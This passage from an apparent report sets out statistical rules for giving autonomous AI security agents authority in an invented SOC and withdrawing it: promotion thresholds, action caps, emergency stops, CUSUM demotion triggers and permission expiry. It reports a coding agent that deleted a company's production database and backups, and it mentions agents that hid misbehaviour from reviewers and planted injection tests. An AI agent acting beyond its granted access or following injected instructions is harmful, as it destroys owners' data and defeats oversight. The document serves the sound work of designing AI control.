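After twenty clean sessions, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. The self-assessment score is also a weak basis for promotion because it compares the agent's confidence with whether the policy engine permitted the action, not whether the action was right. An agent that confidently isolates a healthy laptop within its limits would gain points.

### Comparing the rules

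| Rule | Unit promoted | Main measure | Minimum sample | Statistical confidence | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Whole agent | Accuracy and critical incidents | 2, 4 or 8 weeks | None stated | Two to four named roles |
| AWS | Whole agent | Weighted score with a safety minimum | 50 actions | None stated; 5.8% upper bound if all are clean | None described |
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Correction rate | Separate windows of unspecified size | None stated | A recorded authorisation |
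| Sato | Whole agent | Five separate scores | 20 sessions | Low-confidence flag below 20; 13.9% upper bound if all are clean | A person, always |

None of the four rules sets a maximum failure rate together with a confidence level. Without both, managers can't tell how large a risk they accept when an agent passes.

A minimum period can't replace a minimum number of cases. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers network operations, agents earn promotion by meeting their thresholds for success, speed and human overrides throughout a minimum evaluation period. Suppose two SOCs each run an agent for a quarter without an error. One agent performed 180 isolations, which puts an upper bound of 1.65% on its error rate. The other performed 20, which puts the bound at 13.9%. Both managers could report "three months without an error", but the second agent's error rate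 could be about eight times the first agent's upper bound.

The rule should set a minimum period for collecting cases as well as the number required. A SOC that collects 180 cases in a week may see no month-end payroll run, no holiday staffing and only one attacker's methods.

### Actions that no clean record should promote

For some actions, even a long clean record is too weak to justify removing human approval. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a backup, and a wrong deletion would cost the organisation $10 million. After 299 clean cases, the failure rate could still be 1%, so each unapproved deletion could have an expected loss of $100,000. A person's approval costs perhaps $50. The SOC would need about 600,000 clean cases to bring the highest plausible expected loss down to that amount.

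Taneja and Weber's tool gives each kind of action a severity rank and never promotes those ranked 75 or above, however many approvals the agent has collected. These include accessing credentials, running destructive commands, changing access rights, running code fetched from the internet, deploying software and deleting a code repository.

A live test of the tool suggests that agents attempt such actions in ordinary work. Taneja and Weber gave an agent the instructions for 53 software add-ons that a public registry had cleared, each of which described at least one never-promoted action. The agent attempted one in 23 cases, and the tool stopped all 23. Keeping these approvals also requires few interruptions. The tool interrupted the agent 170 times, but 145 of those interruptions concerned ordinary commands that an operator could allow. Allowing them would leave 25, about one for every two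 add-ons.

A SOC should not rely on a filter to recognise every dangerous command. It is safer to deny the agent's account the permissions those commands need. When Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in ways that kept their effect, their tool missed all three cases that downloaded a script in one command and ran it in another.

In the invented SOC, the list would include deleting logs or backups, wiping machines, isolating domain controllers and changing the agent's own permissions. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent design with a similar restriction. The agent can take reversible containment measures after a second agent has checked the evidence, but a human operator must authorise any irreversible change to the network.

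### A complete rule for workstation isolation

The invented SOC's entry for workstation isolation called for three months of accurate isolations before promotion to L3, and two wrong ones were enough to prevent it. That leaves too much open to serve as a test. The SOC now replaces it with this rule, in which every figure is again invented:

| Part of the rule | Moving workstation isolation from L2 to L3 |
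|---|---|
| Scope | Employee workstations, after a high-confidence detection by the endpoint product |
| Exclusions | Servers, shared machines, computers on the business-critical list, and machines whose logs are missing or late |
| Measure | Share of incidents in which the agent proposes at least one wrong isolation |
| Labelling | An analyst who can't see the agent's recommendation judges each proposal on the evidence available at the time; undetermined counts as wrong |
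| Tolerated rate | Below 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Sample | The next 93 incidents in scope, over at least three months, with at most one failure |
| Planned checks | One, after incident 93; the SOC may stop earlier only to fail the agent |
| Planted tests | 30, including text written to trigger a wrong isolation; no action outside the limits |
| Caps after promotion | Five workstations per incident and ten per day |
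| Approvers | The SOC manager and the head of IT support |
| Expiry | After six months, or on any change to the model, instructions, tools or detector |

The measure counts incidents because one attack can lead to several related isolations. About 40 of the 60 monthly proposals fall within the scope. If these come from 31 incidents a month, the SOC collects its 93 cases in three months. At a rate of 5%, one or two incidents a month would involve a wrong isolation, and the help desk can reconnect a workstation within minutes. The SOC could not justify the same tolerance for a payment server.

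Allowing one failure makes the test fairer to a good agent. An agent that fails in 1% of incidents has a 76% chance of passing, while one that fails in 5% has a 5% chance. Stopping the test at the second failure doesn't change these chances, since the agent has already failed.

The planted tests are a separate requirement because ordinary incidents may include no attempt to manipulate the agent. Thirty tests without a failure don't establish a low failure rate against a determined attacker, so the rule also needs the daily cap. If someone tricks the agent into isolating healthy machines, it can disconnect ten before a person has to decide whether to continue.

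There could also be good reasons to exceed the caps during an outbreak, so the head of incident response may lift them for one incident. As Jarmak advises for emergency exceptions, the record must include the responsible person, the reason, the scope, the evidence available at the time and the follow-up.

The SOC manager wants faster response, and the head of IT support has to deal with the employees who lose the use of their machines. Both must sign off on a promotion, so neither can ignore the other's problems, and the agent's vendor has no vote.

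The expiry clause reflects a distinction in Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) between evidence that is valid and evidence that still applies. The 93 results remain true after a model update, but they describe the old agent. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent stays the same, for example if the company replaces its endpoint detector. Shajari adds that a system should recheck authority when an action takes effect. An isolation still queued when the permission expires should therefore need approval again. Shajari tested the approach only on a simulated trading system, but a SOC can adopt the expiry clause without the rest of the design.

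### One record that passes and one that fails

In the first record, the agent handles 93 incidents in three months and makes one wrong proposal, which was to isolate an administrator's laptop that was running an approved network scan. The observed failure rate is 1.1%, with an upper bound just under 5%. The agent also stays within its limits in all 30 planted tests. Both managers sign, and the agent moves to L3 for six months.

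The second record looks as good as the first on a dashboard. Over three months, reviewers approved 178 of the agent's 180 proposals, or 98.9%. The SOC then excludes servers, low-confidence detections and other cases outside the scope, which leaves 123 proposals from 93 incidents. An analyst judges these cases without seeing the agent's recommendations and finds wrong proposals in three incidents, while a fourth incident remains undetermined.

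The agent does not qualify for promotion because it had four failures and the limit is one. Its observed failure rate is 4.3%, which is below 5%, but the upper bound on that rate is 9.6%. It would have met the Agentic Trust Framework's accuracy requirement, since its accuracy of 95.7% is above 95%. Treating the undetermined case as correct would still leave three failures, which is over the limit.

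The SOC then notices that all three wrong proposals involved software developers, whose tools often resemble malware. It can exclude developers' laptops from the scope, but it must test the narrower rule on new incidents. If it removed those three incidents from the old record, only the undetermined case would still count as a failure. The agent would appear to meet the limit of one, but only because the SOC had redrawn the scope after seeing where the agent went wrong.

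### The cost of an error and the cost of delay

The tolerated failure rate depends on what a mistake costs and what a faster response saves. Let p be the precision of the isolations, L the cost of one wrong isolation, and S the average loss that immediate action prevents in each real attack. If a reviewer would have rejected every wrong isolation and approved every correct one, acting at once pays when:

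p × S > (1 − p) × L

If precision is 95% and each wrong isolation costs $2,000, S must exceed $2,000 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about $105. Out of every 100 isolations, five are wrong and together cost $10,000, which is about $105 for each of the 95 real attacks.

Suppose that leaving a compromised laptop connected until an analyst responds adds a 1% chance of $50,000 in damage. Waiting then costs an average of $500 per attack, nearly five times the break-even amount. For a server whose wrongful isolation costs $200,000, the break-even amount is about $10,500, so avoiding a $500 average loss would not justify isolating it without approval.

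The SOC should calculate only as precisely as its data allow. The failing record is still consistent with a 9.6% failure rate, which would double the break-even for removing the reviewer to about $212. The break-even also depends on how much harm the reviewer prevents, and it falls to about $88 for one who catches only five of every six wrong isolations.

S also varies by time of day. If an analyst answers within two minutes during office hours but takes an hour at night, most of the benefit comes at night. The SOC could keep requiring approval during office hours and let the agent act alone at other times. It could also have an analyst review each isolation immediately afterwards, so that machines isolated by mistake are reconnected quickly. If that cut the cost of a mistake to $300, the break-even would fall to about $16.

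These averages leave out rare disasters. An attacker who learns how to trigger isolations may cause dozens of wrong ones at once, when they would do the most harm. The caps and exclusions limit that loss, so a SOC should not remove them just because the average looks favourable.

### The dispute over speed and full autonomy

Supporters of autonomous response argue that attackers don't wait for approval. Shuja cites a 2025 survey of 739 security leaders in which an average of 56 minutes passed before anyone began work on an alert. Software can respond much sooner. In *SENTINEL-RL*, the language model took a median of 3.78 seconds to write its summary. This was 60% of the total response time, which implies a total of about six seconds. *PocketAgents* (2026) cites the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, as an example of the danger of a slow response.

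These figures show that machines respond faster, but not that responding faster stops more attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared speed with error in a simulation of 73 attack cases. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under two others, the model isolated a machine when sufficiently confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged benign, and passed the rest to a person.

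| Result | Human review | Automatic at 80% confidence | Automatic at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 of 73 | 17 of 73 | Not reported |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | Not reported |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 | Not reported |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful actions per day | Not reported | 2 | 1.3 |

Automation's median containment time was less than a third as long, but it contained only about half as many attacks. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so some of the speed gain may come from the automatic policy handling easier cases. About 12% of the policy's actions were wrongful, such as isolating an engineer who was working on an incident. Raising the confidence threshold to 95% reduced that share only to about 9%. Neither version would likely pass the invented SOC's rule.

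The simulation is still weak evidence against automating isolation alone, because the automatic policies also let the model close alerts, and the paper attributes part of the cost to attacks that the model closed. A SOC could promote isolation and leave closures to analysts, which would probably keep much of the speed without missing those attacks. None of the three simulated policies used that arrangement.

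In *AI in the SOC*, Rowe reports the case against full autonomy made by Dan Petrillo, an executive at the security company BlueVoyant. Petrillo argues that alerts are noisy, context is scattered across tools, and missed attacks do too much harm for agents to run without oversight. The most concrete example is a firewall update that breaks the software that reads its logs. The network may then look quiet to an agent only because evidence has stopped arriving, and people have to reconstruct what happened. Petrillo offers no measurements, but the example is realistic enough to justify excluding machines with missing logs from the isolation rule.

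Shuja responds to a similar position from the research firm Gartner, which predicted in a 2024 report that there would never be an autonomous SOC. Shuja considers this too pessimistic and wants AI to resolve most incidents within limits that people set. But Shuja opposes removing human judgement altogether, and acknowledges that as of April 2026 nobody had independently verified even this partial autonomy in a working SOC. Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* promotes containment at machine speed but still recommends human approval for high-impact actions. All three companies sell security products or services, so none is a neutral judge of how much autonomy customers need.

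The remaining disagreement is mostly about actions that are both high-impact and high-confidence. Shuja's design would carry them out and notify a person, whereas the six government agencies recommend getting approval first. The agencies have the better argument for now, because Shuja lists keeping confidence reliable under attack as an unsolved research problem and expects attackers to target it. High confidence is therefore least dependable in the cases where a mistake would help an attacker most.

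Requiring approval for every routine action also spreads reviewers' attention thinly. Jarmak describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which people who reviewed selected cases detected about 15% more misbehaviour than people who reviewed everything, at the same false-positive rate. The experiment concerned AI agents that hid their misbehaviour, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a SOC. The result still supports using some of the time saved on workstation isolations to examine server isolations more carefully.

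## Checking, limiting and withdrawing autonomy after promotion

At L2, a person gives a verdict on every proposed workstation isolation before it takes effect. Once the invented SOC promotes the agent to L3, about 40 of the 60 monthly isolations go ahead without a verdict. The SOC then no longer learns automatically which isolations were wrong, which it needs to know to decide whether the agent should keep its autonomy. The promotion may also have been a mistake, because an agent that fails in 5% of incidents has a 5% chance of passing the SOC's test.

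### Finding errors without prior approval

For isolations, the simplest replacement is to have an analyst judge every one afterwards. Forty isolations at ten minutes each take less than seven hours a month, and the response doesn't have to wait for the verdict. If the SOC also lets the agent close alerts alone, reviewing all 9,410 monthly closures would take about 1,570 hours and cancel most of the saving. It has to combine several partial checks instead:

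| Check | What it finds | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Common errors in ordinary work | Rare missed attacks |
| Planted cases | Failures on attacks the testers thought of | New attack methods |
| User complaints | Wrong isolations and wrongly disabled accounts | Wrongly closed alerts |
| Reversals | Errors that somebody noticed and could undo | Unnoticed errors and permanent changes |
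| Review after an incident | Missed attacks that came to light | Attacks that nobody has discovered |

AWS continuously runs planted cases as a small share of live traffic. Its system checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones, which is easier to automate than grading a written explanation. It excludes the results from the agent's production figures to avoid distorting them.

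Elastic tracks reversals by recording an analyst's verdict when they close a case and whether the AI's verdict was right. Its agents then read these corrections before they judge similar alerts. This may prevent repeated errors, but it also passes on the analysts' mistakes and gradually changes the agents after the SOC has tested them.

To estimate errors from complaints, the SOC needs to know how often a wrong isolation draws one. It can measure this while analysts still review every isolation. If only half of the wrong isolations drew a complaint, a month without complaints is weak evidence that there were no errors.

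A successful isolation also removes some of the evidence that it was right. The attacker loses access, so the machine shows no further signs of attack, just like a healthy machine isolated by mistake. Reviewers therefore need the evidence the agent had when it acted, and the SOC should examine a few isolated machines thoroughly.

The SOC may not discover a missed attack until months later. After each incident, it should trace the attacker's activity back to any alerts the agent closed, and count the wrongly closed ones as errors in the month the agent closed them. Otherwise the agent's record for a quarter can look free of errors only because investigations are unfinished.

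Some methods are meant to detect deterioration without waiting for correct labels. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between predictive models to judge whether a change in the data is harming performance. They tested the method on several datasets, including a large hospital dataset, and report few false alarms when the change was harmless. A SOC could adapt the idea to decide when to audit more closures, but models that agree may all be making the same error.

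### How automated tools have done damage at scale

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that mistook svchost.exe, a core Windows program, for a virus. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) reports that the outages occurred when McAfee's software tried to clean the file. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) describes machines that kept restarting and lost their network connection. Organisations had spread the update quickly through McAfee's central management tool, but they couldn't use it to reverse the update because the affected machines were offline, so staff had to repair many of them by hand.

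McAfee had tested the update, but in Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, the company says its tests left out the affected combination of Windows and antivirus versions. It also says the fault hit fewer than 1% of its enterprise customers, but some of those had thousands of machines down. A reader who commented on Bruneau's article had a useful safeguard, a test group of machines that received each update first.

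Microsoft Defender made a similar error on 13 January 2023, when an update caused one of its rules to delete files, mostly Windows shortcuts. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that the corrected update stopped the false detections but didn't restore the files. Microsoft had to supply a separate script, which recreated Start menu links for many, but not all, of the affected programs. The error did no damage where customers ran the rule in audit mode, which records a match without acting on it, much like shadow mode.

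An automated response can also do harm when only its inputs are wrong. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* quotes Microsoft's explanation that in April 2025 it found it had been logging some users' sign-in tokens by mistake. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, Microsoft then inadvertently generated false alerts about leaked credentials, and several organisations reported mass lockouts. Underhill's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (2026) reports that a Defender update of 30 April 2026 labelled legitimate certificates as malware. Some administrators found that Defender had removed the certificates from Windows, which needs them to recognise trusted websites and software.

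None of these tools was a language-model agent, and there appears to be no well-documented public case of an AI agent causing damage on this scale in a working SOC. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because few SOCs let agents act alone and those that do have little reason to publish their mistakes. The closest evidence is the simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, where about one in eight automatic containments was wrong. The paper concludes that automation suits only a narrow set of high-confidence actions with a small blast radius.

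An agent can do damage within seconds, as a case from software development shows. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in 2026. The agent was working in a test environment, hit a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Its access token also worked on live systems. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data. Railway's dashboard let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same 48-hour period to that interface.

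### Limits that hold when the agent is wrong

The invented SOC lets the agent disconnect at most five workstations per incident and ten per day. Suppose a faulty detector update flags the same harmless program on 2,000 workstations. If the agent treats each machine as a separate incident, the per-incident cap never takes effect, because every incident involves only one machine. The daily cap stops the agent after ten. Reconnecting ten machines at five minutes each takes 50 minutes, while reconnecting 2,000 would take about 167 hours.

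The agent could still use up its daily allowance of isolations within a minute, before the first employee complains. Adding an hourly limit of three isolations gives people time to notice a pattern. When the agent reaches either limit, the system should hold further isolations for approval and page an analyst, since the cause may be a real outbreak. If several copies of the agent run at once, they have to share one counter.

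Protected systems need the same kind of firm limit. The software that isolates machines should check each one against the inventory and refuse to act if the machine is on the protected list, if it is missing from the inventory or if the lookup fails. The refusal should cover missing machines because a new payment server may run for days before anyone lists it.

These limits have to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. AWS places a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway blocks any call the rules don't allow. It also hides forbidden tools, so the agent is less likely to try them. AWS runs faster checks inside the agent's process as well, but only as a first filter.

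*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) restricts the agent further by letting the language model choose only from a fixed list of intentions, such as isolating a machine. Separate software turns the choice into a prepared command, checks each detail and sends it, so the model never writes a command. This prevents an attacker from persuading the agent to run arbitrary code. The SOC still needs the caps, because isolating the wrong laptop is a valid command.

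A SOC can rely on rollback only if someone has tested it. *SENTINEL-RL* requires the agent to supply a rollback script with every action it proposes, but the script may not work. The McAfee case suggests isolating a spare laptop and checking that the help desk can still reach it. The SOC should repeat this test at night and with ten machines at once, using the same interface as the agent.

The last limit is an emergency stop. AWS's version is a single rule that denies every tool call, typically within seconds. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for a manual stop that works in under a second and a circuit breaker that halts the agent automatically after repeated failures. A SOC probably needs two manual stops, one that blocks only response actions and one that also blocks log searches. The second halts triage and leaves about 330 alerts a day for analysts. Neither stop reconnects machines that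 the agent has already isolated, so whoever uses one also has to start the rollback.

### Choosing a demotion trigger

The first version of the invented SOC's entry for workstation isolation returned the agent to L2 after two wrong isolations. If the SOC counts them per quarter, and the agent carries out n isolations and gets each one wrong with probability p, the chance of at least two errors is:

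1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

At a SOC with 180 isolations a quarter and a wrong-action rate of 1%, the probability of two or more wrong isolations in a quarter is 1 − 0.164 − 0.298, or about 54%. At a SOC with 20 isolations a quarter and a rate of 5%, it is about 26%. The trigger would therefore demote a good agent at the busy SOC in more than half of all quarters, while an agent with five times the error rate would keep its autonomy at the quiet SOC for almost a year on average.

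An error rate adjusts for volume, but it is erratic when there are very few cases. One error in six isolations gives a rate of 17%. A quarterly rate can also hide a sudden decline. If the agent gets 150 isolations right and then eight of the next 30 wrong, its error rate for the quarter is 4.4%, even though it got more than a quarter of the last 30 wrong.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up recent failures but lets old ones fade. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect deterioration in medical AI, describes it as effective for small, gradual changes. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which monitors groups of interacting agents, gives the usual formula:

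S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + Z_t − μ0 − δ)

S_t is the score after case t. In a SOC, Z_t can be 1 if the agent fails in an incident and 0 if it doesn't. The normal failure rate is μ0, and δ is an allowance for small fluctuations. With μ0 = 0.01 and δ = 0.015, each failure adds 0.975 to the score and each success subtracts 0.025, but the score never falls below zero. Suppose the SOC demotes the agent when the score reaches 2. Two failures can't raise the score from zero to 2, but three within 40 incidents can, as can four within 80.

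The table applies each trigger to the invented SOC's 93 incidents a quarter, assuming that analysts judge every one:

| Trigger | Agent that fails in 1% of incidents | Agent that fails in 5% of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures in a quarter | Demoted in 24% of quarters | Demoted in 95% of quarters |
| Three failures in a quarter | Demoted in 7% of quarters | Demoted in 85% of quarters |
| Failure rate above 5% for the quarter | Demoted in 0.3% of quarters | Demoted in 50% of quarters |
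| CUSUM score of 2 | Demoted after about 1,900 incidents, or five years, on average | Demoted after about 74 incidents, or ten weeks, on average |

The chart is the best choice for the invented SOC because it rarely demotes the good agent and usually catches the bad one within a quarter. If the agent's failure rate rose to 10%, the chart would catch it after about 31 incidents, or one month. But the chart is slow when data is scarce. At 20 incidents a quarter, 74 incidents take eleven months to arrive. If analysts at the invented SOC judged only a random 25% of incidents, catching the 5% agent would take more than nine months.

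Experience with such charts comes mainly from other fields. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found that a CUSUM chart detected lasting drops in performance with little delay and few false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested alarms on clinical risk models, does not recommend a standard threshold. The strictest threshold it tested eliminated false alarms in one group of patients, but would have let a degraded model keep scoring patients for longer. It recommends that users decide beforehand how many false alarms they can accept, and set the threshold with data from their own population.

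*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* adjusts the alarm threshold automatically. As printed, its formula raises the threshold far more after each case without an alarm than it lowers it after each alarm, so the alarm would gradually stop working. A SOC should use a fixed threshold and change it only by a recorded decision.

### Immediate demotion and slow promotion

Some failures are serious enough that the SOC shouldn't wait for a pattern. AWS demotes an agent at once when its safety score drops below the minimum or when the system detects a prompt injection. It also reinstalls the last version that passed its tests. The Cloud Security Alliance requires automatic demotion from its highest level after any significant incident, so a SOC that adopts its framework has to define "significant" in advance. The invented SOC could use these rules:

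| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent isolates a protected machine, exceeds a cap or follows an instruction hidden in an email or log | Stop all response actions and return them to L2 |
| The CUSUM score reaches 2 | Return workstation isolation to L2 |
| Analysts are more than a week behind in judging isolations | Return workstation isolation to L2 until they catch up |
| The agent reaches its daily cap without exceeding it | Keep the level, but hold further isolations for approval |

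The rule about late reviews matters because the chart records no failures when nobody checks.

The system should demote an agent automatically, but a person should decide whether to promote it. If workstation isolation is demoted by mistake, the SOC has to do about seven hours of approvals a month and responds more slowly, which it can tolerate while it investigates. To stop isolations that are already queued, Shajari attaches a version number to each authorisation and increases the current number whenever the agent's authority changes. The system then rejects any queued action with an old number.

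If the SOC promotes and demotes at the same threshold, an agent scoring close to it will keep moving between tiers. AWS leaves a five-point gap, so an agent needs at least 96 points to enter the highest tier but loses that tier only when its score falls below 91.

The right size for the gap depends on how much the score varies by chance. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, accuracy over 50 actions has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. Accuracy makes up only a quarter of AWS's score, so this variation moves the total by about 0.8 points, and a five-point gap is wide by comparison. If a SOC used accuracy alone, five points would be only 1.6 standard deviations, and a few chance errors could easily move the score across the gap.

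The hypothetical SOC creates a gap in a different way. It uses the chart to demote the agent but promotes it again only after a new three-month test on 93 incidents. If a faulty detector caused the failures, the SOC should fix it before starting that test.

### Permissions that expire

Triggers work only if someone notices the event, so each permission should also have an end date. Security teams already set end dates on temporary policy exceptions. A permission above L2 falls back to L2 on its end date until the responsible person renews it based on the agent's recent record. The agent can keep working, but people have to approve actions it used to take alone, and this extra work gives them a reason to decide on renewal promptly.

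The invented SOC's permission lasts six months, during which analysts judge about 186 incidents. With four failures, the observed failure rate is 2.2% and the upper bound is 4.9%, just inside the tolerated 5%. A fifth failure would raise the bound to 5.6%, and the SOC manager should then let the permission lapse or narrow it. Permission for an action with a larger blast radius should have a shorter term, if enough cases arrive in that time to support a decision.

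Expiry can cause problems if the fallback needs more staff than the SOC has. Staff can manage 60 isolation approvals a month, but not 9,410 closures. The SOC should begin the renewal review a month before a permission expires. It should also record how many permissions have expired without a decision, and how many were renewed without anyone looking at the record.

### Changes that reopen the decision

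Shajari lists many changes that can undermine the case for an agent's authority, including changes to its model, instructions, tools, memory or surroundings. In Shajari's example, an unchanged trading agent loses authority because the market has become more volatile than it was during testing. The proposed system records which evidence depends on which conditions, so that a change reopens only the affected permissions. A SOC can apply the same principle with a simple table:

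| Change | What the SOC should test again | What it can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every action class | The old cases and their labels, but not the old results |
| New instructions or accumulated memory | Every action class that uses them | Results for unaffected classes |
| New tool or permission | Every class in which the agent can use it | Results for classes that can't reach it |
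| New detector or detection rule | Cases that start from its alerts | Results for other detectors |
| New attack method | Detection of that method and resistance to its tricks | Results for other attacks, if they still occur |

AWS retests the agent after every change to its instructions, configuration or tools. *SENTINEL-RL* requires every model update to catch a minimum share of attacks before release. Such tests take hours instead of months because they reuse old cases. The invented SOC can replay the saved evidence from its 93 incidents and examine every case where the new version decides differently. A replay reveals obvious deterioration but, as before the first promotion, it doesn't replace evidence from live work.

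There is no established rule for how much the old version's results should count, but one option is to give them less weight. Suppose the old version handled 93 incidents without a failure, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 3.2%. If each incident counts as half a case, the SOC has the equivalent of 46.5 cases and a bound of 6.2%, so it needs another 12 incidents without a failure to get below 5%. The weight of one half is a guess. The safest weight for a new model is zero, because it may fail in ways the old one never did, while correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions may justify a weight close to one.

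Strict retesting conflicts with frequent updates. If the vendor replaces the model every two months and the SOC needs three months of cases, the agent will never qualify. The SOC can ask the vendor to keep a tested version available for longer. It can also collect evidence on the new version by running it in shadow mode while the old one continues to act. If the vendor offers neither option, isolation should stay at L2.

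### Staff who can take the work back

A SOC can demote an agent only if people are available to do the agent's work. Suppose the invented SOC had ten analysts, let the agent close alerts alone and then moved eight analysts to other jobs. The remaining two have about 334 hours a month, and the agent's 590 escalations take 98 of those hours. In the rest, they could check about 1,400 of the 9,410 closures. If the agent began missing attacks, the SOC could formally demote it, but two analysts could not take over its work.

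The SOC could prepare a partial demotion instead. In the earlier example, 600 closures involved administrator accounts or followed a failed search, and they contained three of the five misses. Checking those 600 takes 100 hours, which two analysts can manage. The SOC can also arrange outside help for emergencies, though outside analysts won't know which odd-looking activity is normal in that organisation.

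Analysts may also lose the ability to do the work well. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens listed loss of skill among the effects that designers of automation should consider. Kersten and colleagues found that junior analysts often relied on their memory of similar cases, and people who no longer handle alerts can't build up that memory. This makes a decline plausible, but the evidence is indirect because neither paper measured analysts before and after an agent took over. Bono's trial showed that people follow an agent's wrong verdicts while they can see them, but it did not show that they judge worse once the agent is gone.

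A SOC can measure this effect. Before promotion, it tests how well its analysts judge a set of alerts without the agent, then repeats the test with comparable alerts every few months. Between tests, it can have analysts handle a random 5% of alerts without the agent. In the invented SOC with all ten analysts, that is 500 alerts and about 83 hours of work a month. These alerts also provide labels that the agent hasn't influenced.

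Only about five of those 500 alerts would be malicious, so each analyst would see a real attack about once every two months. That is too little practice for the cases that matter most, so the SOC should add planted attacks to the analysts' share. Junior staff need more of these than others do, because they used to learn from routine triage. The SOC should also run an occasional shift with the agent switched off, including at night, and record how long analysts take to isolate a compromised machine.
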